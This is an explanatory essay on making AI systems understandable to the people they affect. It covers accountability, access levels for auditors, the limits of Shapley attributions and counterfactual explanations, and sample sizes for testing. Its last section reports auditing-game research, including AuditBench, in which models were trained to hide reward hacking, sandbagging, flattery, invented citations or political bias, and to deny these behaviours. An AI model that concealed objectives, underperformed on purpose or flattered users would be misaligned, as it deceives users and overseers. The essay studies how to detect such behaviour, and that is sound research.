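# Making AI systems readable to the people who depend on them: interpretability, audits and accountability

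## What it means for an AI system to be readable, and to whom

An AI system is readable to someone to the extent that they can find out what it does and why. This matters because organisations now use AI systems to score, rank, answer and refuse people who cannot examine those systems. Several fields work on the problem, mostly separately. Computer scientists who do interpretability research try to explain a model's behaviour, often by examining its internal workings. Lawyers argue about explanations, which are accounts given to someone of why a system produced a particular output. Regulators and campaigners ask for audits, which are systematic checks of a system or an organisation against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Many of these people say their goal is accountability, an idea much older than computers.

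### The model and the system around it

A model is a mathematical function: numbers go in and other numbers come out. Take a benefits office that wants to decide which applicants to investigate for fraud. The simplest model it could use is a points system:

score = 2 × (changes of address this year) + 3 × (missed appointments)

Suppose a model scores applicants by adding 2 points for each time they moved and 3 points for each appointment they missed. The 2 and the 3 are the model's weights. An applicant who moved twice and missed one appointment scores 7, and anyone can check that by hand.

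In older software, a programmer chose numbers like these by hand. In machine learning, a training program sets them. It runs the model on past cases, compares each output with the known answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The most capable models are neural networks, which stack weighted sums in layers. Each node takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, applies a simple rule (say, "replace a negative total with zero") and passes the result on. These in-between results are the activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input. The last layer's numbers are the output. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but that may not help much, because the middle layers "often bear no human-interpretable patterns", according to the magazine Nautilus.

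A chatbot's model does the same thing with text. Software splits the conversation into short pieces and turns them into numbers, and the model calculates a probability for each piece that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce the whole reply, including when that reply is a refusal.

People rarely deal with a model on its own. The benefits office also has application forms, files on past investigations that served as training data, and a threshold that somebody chose, such as 8 points. A caseworker opens the flagged file, a manager decides how many investigations the office can afford, and there may or may not be an appeals procedure. The chatbot also has standing instructions that the user never sees, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and stored conversations. Usually one organisation (the developer)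 built the model and another (the deployer, perhaps a clinic or a bank) put it to use.

The reason for an AI system's output can lie outside the model. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, retell a story from the 1990s about researchers who wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of their models consisted of plain rules, and it treated asthma as a sign of *lower* risk. The rule was readable, but its cause was in the hospital. Staff sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, so they tended to recover, and the data recorded the recoveries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component as if it were the whole.

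### Two systems and four readers

The benefits office and the chatbot are useful to compare because people encounter them differently. An applicant for benefits never uses the fraud score and may not know it exists, while a chatbot's users talk to it directly. But the affected people, meaning those whose lives a system's outputs change, also include some who have never used the chatbot, such as a man it falsely describes as having a criminal record.

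| Reader | What they would want to know of the fraud score | What they would want to know of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| An affected person | Why did the office pick me? Is one of my records wrong, and who can correct it? | Why did I get a refusal, or that answer? Can I act on it? Who can see what I typed? |
| A union or community group | Does the score fall harder on our members? Who chose the inputs? | Does it work worse in our language? Is an employer using it to judge staff? |
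| A professional auditor | Are the error rates what the office states? Do caseworkers follow the written procedure? | Do the promised safeguards exist, and do they hold under attack? Is the version on test the version in use? |
| The developer | Which inputs cause the mistakes? Will accuracy hold when applicants change? | What in the model produces the bad answer? Will a repair break something else? |

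An explanation that helps one of these readers can be useless to another. Vaughan and Wallach give the example of a person who is refused a loan by a bank. She may want a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output ("with £2,000 less debt you would have had the loan"). A data scientist looking for a fault in the model would learn much less from that explanation. A union would also learn little, since one member's counterfactual doesn't show whether the bank treats members as a group differently.

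### Who has to be legible to whom

Readability is a relation between a system and a reader. The best-known writing on this relation concerns the reverse case, in which an institution reads the people who depend on it. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the efforts of states to read their people. *Legibility & Control* (Carson, 2011) summarises Scott's meaning as arranging a population to make taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion simpler. Premodern states knew very little about who their subjects were or what land they held. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) uses personal names as an example. Local names work very well for locals, who know whom they mean, but a state needs names that let an official "stranger" pick out the right person in any town.

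In his book *Seeing Like a State*, Scott compares official records to "abridged maps". They show only the slice of life that interested the official, and the state can use its power to remake what they depict. A benefits file works in the same way. A claimant who sleeps at her partner's flat three nights a week has to be recorded as "single" or "cohabiting" because the form has only those two boxes, and her payments depend on which one is ticked.

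The demand for readable AI reverses the usual direction, because people want to understand the office that keeps files on them. The blogger David MacIver explains why this is hard to get in *Legibility as a relationship*. He objects that Scott treats legibility as a property of the thing observed, when a thing is only ever legible *to* someone, and how legible it is depends on how much work that person must do to understand it. Each village's weights and measures were as legible as the next village's, and the work lay in translating between them. A government had hundreds of local standards to translate and the power to impose its own, so merchants became legible to the government but not the reverse. Similarly, claimants at the benefits office describe themselves in the office's categories, while the office is under little pressure to describe its model in theirs.

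Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people who live under automated decisions need reasons they can understand and evaluate, because without such reasons even accurate decisions look arbitrary.

International guidance on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now applies the same idea by treating legibility and auditability as separate principles. An agent is auditable if somebody can reconstruct what it did, and legible if its plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps are presented in terms that deployers, users and affected outsiders can follow. A complete log that only engineers can understand makes an agent auditable but not legible.

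### Three sources of opacity

The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why readers cannot simply look inside an AI system, which people had been treating as one. The legal philosopher John Danaher set them out in a blog post, *What's happening inside the black box* (2016).

Some opacity is deliberate. Companies keep their methods secret because competitors would copy them, and government agencies do so because they fear that people would game the system. A benefits office, for example, could plausibly argue that if it published the points it assigns for missed appointments, fraudsters would turn up on time. Because this kind of opacity is a choice, people can remove it by changing secrecy laws or appointing auditors to inspect the systems on the public's behalf.

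Lack of technical training is another cause of opacity. Most people could not read the source code even if every organisation released it. As remedies, Danaher mentions coding lessons in schools and Burrell's suggestion of specialist journalists who explain these systems to everyone else.

The scale of a model can also make it unreadable. A system trained on billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, may work by rules that do not match any human categories, so even experts with full access cannot say which rules produced a result. Danaher thought in 2016 that the only solution was to redesign systems so they did not rely on such models. Interpretability researchers hope to make these models understandable instead.

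These causes can combine. A union that forces the benefits office to hand over its code has overcome secrecy, but may still need to hire a programmer to read it. The programmer can make sense of a points system in an afternoon, but if the code contains a large neural network, the programmer won't be able to understand it either.

### Accountability, part by part

In 1085 William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned, and his agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The survey is a very clear case of Scott's legibility. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) also traces the modern concept of accountability to it. Since then the relationship has almost completely reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to give the account.

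Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly, as a relation with several parts, all of which have to be there. With the benefits office as the example, they are these:

- There is an actor, here the office, and a specific forum to which it answers, such as a court, a parliament or an audit body. The public at large is too vague to count.
- The actor has an obligation to come forward. The obligation can be formal or informal, and Bovens even allows one that the actor imposes on itself, as in a voluntary audit.
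- The actor must explain and justify its conduct. Publicity material does not qualify. For the office, "conduct" covers the choice of training data and of the threshold as well as the single decision.
- The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
- The actor may face consequences. These range from fines to a ruined reputation, and another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman reports to a parliament that then leans on a minister. What counts is that a sanction is possible, whether or not anyone uses it.

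Under this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. An office that posts its model online informs the public without answering to anyone in particular. Bovens classifies consulting claimants before launch as participation rather than accountability, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and adds a last step, updating the system, arguing that the point of judging past behaviour is to improve future behaviour. Kun sometimes writes as though the AI itself should answer and face the sanction. His working version, in which the forum questions "a responsible party", is more practical, because a fraud-scoring system can't be fined. With the chatbot, that party could be the developer or the deployer, and each has some reason to blame the other.

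### Three levels of access

How much a reader can learn about an AI system depends partly on how much access the reader has to it. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that are usable in most of the debate.

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Someone testing the fraud score could make up a thousand applicants who differ only in postcode and compare their scores.

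White-box access lets the tester examine or change the model's weights and activations. The tester can trace how the postcode moves through the layers, or train the model further to see what else it can do. There are many levels of access between black-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited views of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each output.

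Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, documents, internal test results, logs and, in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, interviews with staff. It is a separate kind of access, not a higher level of access to the model, because a person can have every weight of the fraud model and still not know which past investigations it was trained on. Definitions vary slightly. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access and excludes only the training data. That paper also argues that auditors should have at least black-box access.

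Most affected people have less access than any of this. The chatbot's users do have black-box access, since they can ask it the same question in many ways. But the benefits applicant can't submit a made-up application with different details to see what changes. She gets one output, and the office may not tell her about it.

### The main proposals

The remedies on offer differ in which reader they serve and which kind of opacity they attack.

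- Interpretability researchers build tools that read a model's internals, and Casper and colleagues want outside auditors to have the access to use them.
- Cynthia Rudin and other computer scientists prefer simpler models. As Vaughan and Wallach report, they hold that for many tasks, some of them in criminal justice and healthcare, a model that people can check is nearly as accurate as one they cannot.
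- Some lawyers put the individual's right to an explanation first. European data protection law already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are the best way to provide it.
- Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to audit the companies that build the most capable models, using confidential information. They doubt that publication alone can do the job, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.
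- Abiri favours public disclosure of a particular kind: rulebooks and logs of changes that ordinary people can follow, together with an impartial second look at contested decisions.
- Others would have affected people do the inspecting. Kun counts among the possible forums stakeholder groups that start their own audits of developers and publicise what they find.

Sceptics raise two different objections. *Against Interpretability* (2020), a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, challenges the widespread agreement that machine learning has a "black box problem" and that the problem is important. Other sceptics accept that the systems are opaque but say that the problem is power. Kun, who does not oppose transparency, agrees with them that understanding an AI's actions does not by itself offset the imbalance between the system and the people it affects. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like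 body, reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that such a board can justify how Meta uses its power over speech, but not why Meta should have that power. Similarly, a claimant at the benefits office could understand her score completely and still want to know who decided that people like her should be scored.

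## What can be shown on paper about explanations and testing

Mathematics can settle some questions about these proposals without an experiment. For example, it can show that a popular kind of explanation can mislead people even when the software computes it perfectly, and that a test of a thousand cases may be far too small to find what the tester is looking for. These results hold for every system that meets their assumptions, so the assumptions are worth checking.

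### Dividing the credit for a score

A feature attribution explains an output by giving each input factor a share of the credit or blame. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The widely used SHAP method applies this to models by treating the input factors as the players.

Write v(S) for the average score when the program fixes the factors in a set S at the applicant's own values and lets the rest vary across a comparison population. With n factors, the share of factor j is

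φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves j out, and |S| is the number of factors in S. In words: reveal the factors one at a time, note how far the average score moves when j appears, and average that movement over all the possible orders.

Suppose the benefits office gives each applicant a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. For one applicant, revealing only her income moves the figure to 0.6, revealing only her postcode moves it to 0.3, and revealing both gives her actual score, 0.2.

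- If income comes first, it adds 0.1 (from 0.5 to 0.6). If it comes second, it subtracts 0.1 (from 0.3 to 0.2). Its share is the average, which is 0.
- If postcode comes first, it subtracts 0.2. If it comes second, it subtracts 0.4. Its share is −0.3.

The shares add up to −0.3, which is exactly the gap between her score and the average. But income gets nothing, although it moved the score in both orders. Here is a model that would produce those numbers, if the four kinds of claimant are equally common:

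| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Higher income | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The applicant has a lower income and lives in postcode A. If she found a better-paid job, her fraud score would double to 0.4, but a letter listing "income: 0" would have led her to expect no change. The opposite mistake is also possible. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a factor irrelevant to a prediction can receive a nonzero share.

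This problem is not limited to one formula. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the output being explained and the average output. Linear means that where a model just adds up separate effects, each factor's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

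A reader who has only the attributions may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem concerns the reader's worst-case success rate on models where the answer is "raise" and worst-case success rate on models where it is "lower". These two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, a total the reader could reach by ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin.

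The proof works because the shares depend on the comparison population as well as on the applicant. Someone could leave the model's outputs unchanged for people like her and change them for people unlike her until her income's share was any number they chose. This requires only a comparison population that includes some people unlike her and a sufficiently flexible type of model, such as a neural network.

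Because a worst-case theorem doesn't prove that most attributions for real models are wrong, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of the tasks. They also point out that Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied the entry criteria for cancer trials, had read Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the trial's results. That inference is invalid in general, for the same reason that the letter about income was misleading.

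Some methods remain reliable despite the theorem. If the model is linear, like the points system for address changes and missed appointments, attributions describe it correctly. For very small changes, the gradient, which measures how steeply the score is changing at the applicant's exact position, is reliable. Anyone who can query the model can also change an input and see what happens to the output. Suppose there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, and we want to know whether a 5% change in an input can shift the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries will catch such an effect about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵) if only one input is in question. For ten inputs that may act together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed. The applicant has no way to run these queries, though the office could do it overnight.

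*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single factors can fail even for extremely simple functions when some of the factors are correlated. It proposes attributions to groups of factors instead, which can succeed. In the benefits example, an honest letter would attribute −0.3 to income and postcode together, without splitting it between them.

### The smallest change that would have helped

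Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing the credit at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that would help people to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without their having to learn how the model works. Their method looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x as closely as possible but whose score f(x′) reaches a target y′:

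find the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and d measures the distance between the real applicant and the imaginary one. The program raises λ step by step until the imaginary applicant's score is close enough to the target. This is much like training a model, except that the search changes the imaginary applicant's data and keeps the model's weights fixed.

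Take the points system again (2 points per move, 3 per missed appointment), and suppose the office investigates anyone with 8 points or more. An applicant who moved twice and missed two appointments has 10. The office could truthfully tell her either of these things:

- "If you had missed one appointment fewer, you would have scored 7 and we would not have investigated you."
- "If you had not moved this year, you would have scored 6 and we would not have investigated you."

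Which of them describes the smallest change depends on d. If d only counts changes, the first is smaller, at one change against two. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor usually varies from person to person (they use the median absolute deviation, the middle value of everyone's distance from the median). Say that many claimants in this district live in temporary housing, so the typical deviation is three moves but only one missed appointment. The first change then has size 1 and the second has size 2/3, so the letter about moving house describes the smaller change.

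So whoever picks the distance function also decides which true statement the applicant receives. A woman who moved twice to get away from a violent partner can do very little with "if you had not moved". The letter about appointments could help her a lot if the office itself had cancelled one of them, because she would then know which record to dispute. Wachter and colleagues recommend sending several different counterfactuals for this reason.

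They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the program calculated that the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 (American grade averages normally stop at about 4) and a slightly better exam score to be predicted average first-year grades. With the adjusted distance, the student would have needed an exam score of 34.9, with no change in grades.

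In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the counterfactuals for black students included being white, which revealed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the same network had scored them. A claimant whose letter doesn't mention ethnicity therefore can't conclude that ethnicity played no part. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and write that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

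### Models that fit on an index card

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining opaque models is the wrong project for high-stakes decisions. If a separate explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So every separate explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with a fraud score for 90% of applicants, one in ten letters explaining the scores is wrong, and the recipients can't tell which. An explanation can also reproduce the scores while using different inputs, for example by citing postcodes when the model uses missed appointments and the two are correlated.

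Rudin's alternative is to build a model that people can read directly. Rudin calls it a myth that such a model must be less accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

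Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, though, because it is opaque only because it is secret. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and people could probably read it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is a better example. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable model did just as well on the data and won one of the prizes.

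One reason simple models do so well is that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 100 claimants have identical files, and 30 of them turn out to have made false claims. Any model that works from the files has to treat all 100 alike. If it flags nobody it makes 30 mistakes, and if it flags everybody it makes 70. No neural network can make fewer than 30 mistakes, and a rule that fits on an index card can do equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that data about people are often noisy in this way, because what happens to someone next may depend on something like whether they find a new job.

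The full argument relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many datasets can be fitted by many different models with almost the same accuracy. Noise makes it easy for a complicated model to learn chance patterns in the training data, so analysts use simpler types of model. Among those, a larger fraction come close to the best. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a model can be proved to exist before anyone has found it. One important condition is that the simpler type of model can approximate the more complicated type well.

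That argument shows only that a readable model probably exists. Finding it may still be hard, since the search is a difficult computing problem and many organisations don't employ anyone who could carry it out. Vaughan and Wallach also cite a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that simplicity and fairness can conflict. The Rashomon effect raises a further problem for the benefits office. If two equally accurate models flag different people, a claimant flagged by only one of them can reasonably ask why the office chose that one.

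The most common reply to Rudin is that nobody has a points system that can hold a conversation or recognise a face. Rudin partly agrees, and in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems, mostly ones where the data would fit in a table. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is no noise to help simple models match complex ones, and very complex networks dominate work on images and language. In 2018 Rudin described a halfway option, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images and displays the matches. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. But the layers that calculate the resemblance are still an ordinary neural network, and nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose chatbot.

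The argument is still strong where it applies. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box if a readable model performs equally well, or at least require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. The benefits office could comply with either rule because its data are the kind Rudin has in mind, but the chatbot's developer would have no readable model to compare the chatbot with.

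### How many cases a test needs

The other main way to learn about a system is to test it. Suppose the office's software mixes up two claimants' files at random in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n test cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of the fault in any one case, is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases has a 9.5% chance of showing it. A test of 10,000 cases has a 63% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 cases, or roughly 3 divided by p. At that rate, an office that handles a million claims a year would mix up about a hundred people's files.

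That calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens when they don't. Say the office tests its fraud score on old files, in which 1 claimant in 10,000 used a new phone app, and the model wrongly flags every app user and nobody else. Next year 20% of claimants use the app. The lower bound on the average error of any estimate from m test files is

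(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is how common the trigger is in the test (0.0001), δ is how common it is in use (0.2), and L is the difference that the trigger makes to the error rate (here 1). With 1,000 files this comes to about 0.045. So no statistical method, however clever, can guarantee an estimate of next year's error rate that is off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average.

The bound holds for someone who draws files at random and doesn't know that the app matters. An auditor who had read the office's plans for the app could find the fault that morning by checking the files of a handful of app users. When a fault is rare, knowing where to look can help more than running tens of thousands of extra tests.

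Unequal treatment takes another calculation. Suppose the office refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 25% of applicants from another. A statistician who wants to detect that difference has to pick two error rates. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm if the groups are really treated alike, and 80% power, which means a 4 in 5 chance of noticing if they are not. The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

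(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that match those two choices. A cruder disparity is much easier to find: to tell 20% from 40% takes only about 80 cases per group.

A single applicant can learn much less from her own case. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the office refuses people like her at the 20% rate or the 25% rate. After it refuses her, she should put the probability of the higher rate at 56% (0.25 ÷ 0.45), barely above the 50% she started with. No explanation of her own case can show her which rate is right, because that depends on what happened to two thousand other people. A union or a claimants' group could find out by pooling its members' letters. It would still have to check whether the two groups differ in some relevant way, since unequal refusal rates don't prove discrimination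 on their own.

Someone with black-box access can test the software with two made-up applicants who differ only in postcode. If the software always gives the same score for the same input, a difference between their scores shows that postcode matters in that case. This doesn't replace the group comparison, because a model can make no use of ethnicity and still reject one ethnic group more often through inputs correlated with ethnicity.

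Unlike the office, a claimants' group hears mainly from people who have something to complain about. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to use complaints despite this bias. Suppose lone parents make up 20% of claimants but 35% of complainants, so their share of complainants is 1.75 times their share of claimants. This may be partly because lone parents complain more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per actual harm as claimants do on average, their true rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

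The weak point is the 1.25, which nobody can estimate from the complaints alone. If lone parents filed 1.75 times as many complaints per actual harm as claimants do on average, the whole difference could disappear. But on records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method picked out groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that researchers had originally used. Few complaint systems try anything like this. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many have no deliberate way of combining reports, and those systems seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

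### Whether sending queries is enough

This bears on a dispute about how much access auditors need. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than sending inputs and seeing outputs. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

They first argue that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. In general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The arithmetic of rare faults supports their argument, at least for large models, but it doesn't apply to every system that affects people's lives. If the points system accepts 0 to 12 changes of address and 0 to 52 missed appointments, it has 689 possible inputs, and an auditor could try them all.

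Black-box access also prevents an auditor from testing the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor sees only the refusal, which may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. This premise seems hard to dispute, and it matters for accountability because different people may be responsible for the model and the filter.

An audit's results also depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask. A system could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning. Being able to examine a model's weights reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because auditors still have to decide what to look for.

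Support for the premise about explanations is more mixed. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box counterfactual methods fail to identify which inputs really cause an output, and that chatbots' explanations of their own answers tend not to match how the model arrived at them. They expect white-box access to help because it allows gradient-based methods. But the impossibility theorem covers one of those methods, Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues could guarantee repeated querying, which needs only black-box access, for the narrow question of whether a particular input matters for a particular applicant.

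Casper and colleagues say that black-box tests offer little help with repairs, since about all a developer can do with a list of failures is train the model on them, which may leave the cause in place. This matters a great deal to developers, but less to a claimants' group that wants to prove the fault exists. Casper and colleagues also warn that the organisation under examination can game both explanations and audits.

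They also argue that access to the weights lets auditors search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, and train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Auditors may also be able to gather evidence that a problem is absent, which is very hard to do from outside. One example in the argument is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. From outside, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be much better evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to users' politics.

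The value of such evidence depends on the tool. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a system's risk with a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations for signs of a hidden trigger. The number grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ is the quality of the probe on a scale from 0 to 1, so a probe half as good needs four times as many samples. The quality of the available tools has to be measured by experiment. The comparison with black-box testing somewhat favors the probe, because Srivastava lets only the white-box evaluator use samples from the system's real users.

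Companies object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is secure and also flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

Outside-the-box access carries less risk of leaking model weights, and it may be the kind that matters most for the benefits office. If the office's model added points for living in a certain district, an auditor could confirm this from the weights or from a thousand queries. But only the training files could show that investigators had spent years looking for fraud mainly in that district, and had therefore found most of it there.

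## Laboratory tests of tools that read a model's internals

Auditors who can see a model's weights and activations still need tools to make sense of them. Researchers judge such a tool by its uplift, meaning how much it improves someone's ability to find out how a model behaves, or why. The main tests date from 2025 and 2026 and used language models, so we learn far more from them about chatbots than about fraud-scoring systems. In the two largest tests, the tools helped a little with some models and not at all with others.

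### Three tools and what their users see

When a chatbot's model processes a conversation, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A single number rarely matches anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a mixture of a few ingredients, which researchers call features. Suppose the list had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the available features included the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The autoencoder could then write the list as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Nobody chooses the features in advance. In a common version, a training program finds them by running the autoencoder on a huge number of activations and adjusting it to minimise

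|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the list rebuilt from the features, and each f is the strength of one feature, which cannot be negative. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ sets how costly. Afterwards a language model reads passages in which a feature was strong and writes a label for it, such as "AI regulation".

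The user sees labels and strengths for each token, usually far too many of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of these readings, many of them about syntax or the choice of a particular word. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the autoencoder. In one test conversation, a model had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged features lost some detail. An AI judge using them picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% using the ordinary features.

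An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. The user runs the target model on a text, then gives the oracle the activations from part of that text and a question, such as "What is this model avoiding?" The oracle replies in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to use than a list of features. However, the reply depends on the question, and its fluency doesn't show whether it is correct.

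A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question from the user, who picks some tokens and gets a short passage about each. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Nothing in this procedure requires the passage to include the reason for the studied model's answer.

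All three tools need white-box access, which few affected people could get. They also need a reader with the right training. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on anything clinically relevant. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" would be no use to her.

### Auditing games

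A tool for explaining models is hard to test when nobody knows the right explanation. An auditing game solves this because researchers choose the answer in advance. They train a model to have a particular behaviour and not to reveal it, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it.

Later studies build on a game that Marks and colleagues (2025) ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking (getting high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the marking), then trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues made some models "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests, and investigators with only black-box access could not identify which ones did.

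Games with human players are hard to repeat because skilled auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as the investigators, since an agent can begin each game with no memory of the last one.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a much larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional chatbot with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered every user, another invented citations when people asked for sources on AI safety, and a third slightly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

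The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first many of the models readily produced replies admitting the behaviour, so the researchers collected these replies and used another model to rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. They then trained some models on the rewritten replies alone. They also trained the rest on the original admissions as examples of what not to write, which made those models' behaviour harder to detect.

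The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and write its standing instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool. This standard is generous, because an investigation could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. Clients would be unlikely to accept that many false findings from a professional auditor.

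The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious from a few normal replies. The best tool was a black-box tool that raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write varied openings, which the target continued as raw text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. Making the target generate the user's side of a conversation gave 53.2%, and forcing its replies to begin with particular words gave 51.6%. Without the second AI model to write the prompts, these three techniques did no better than chat.

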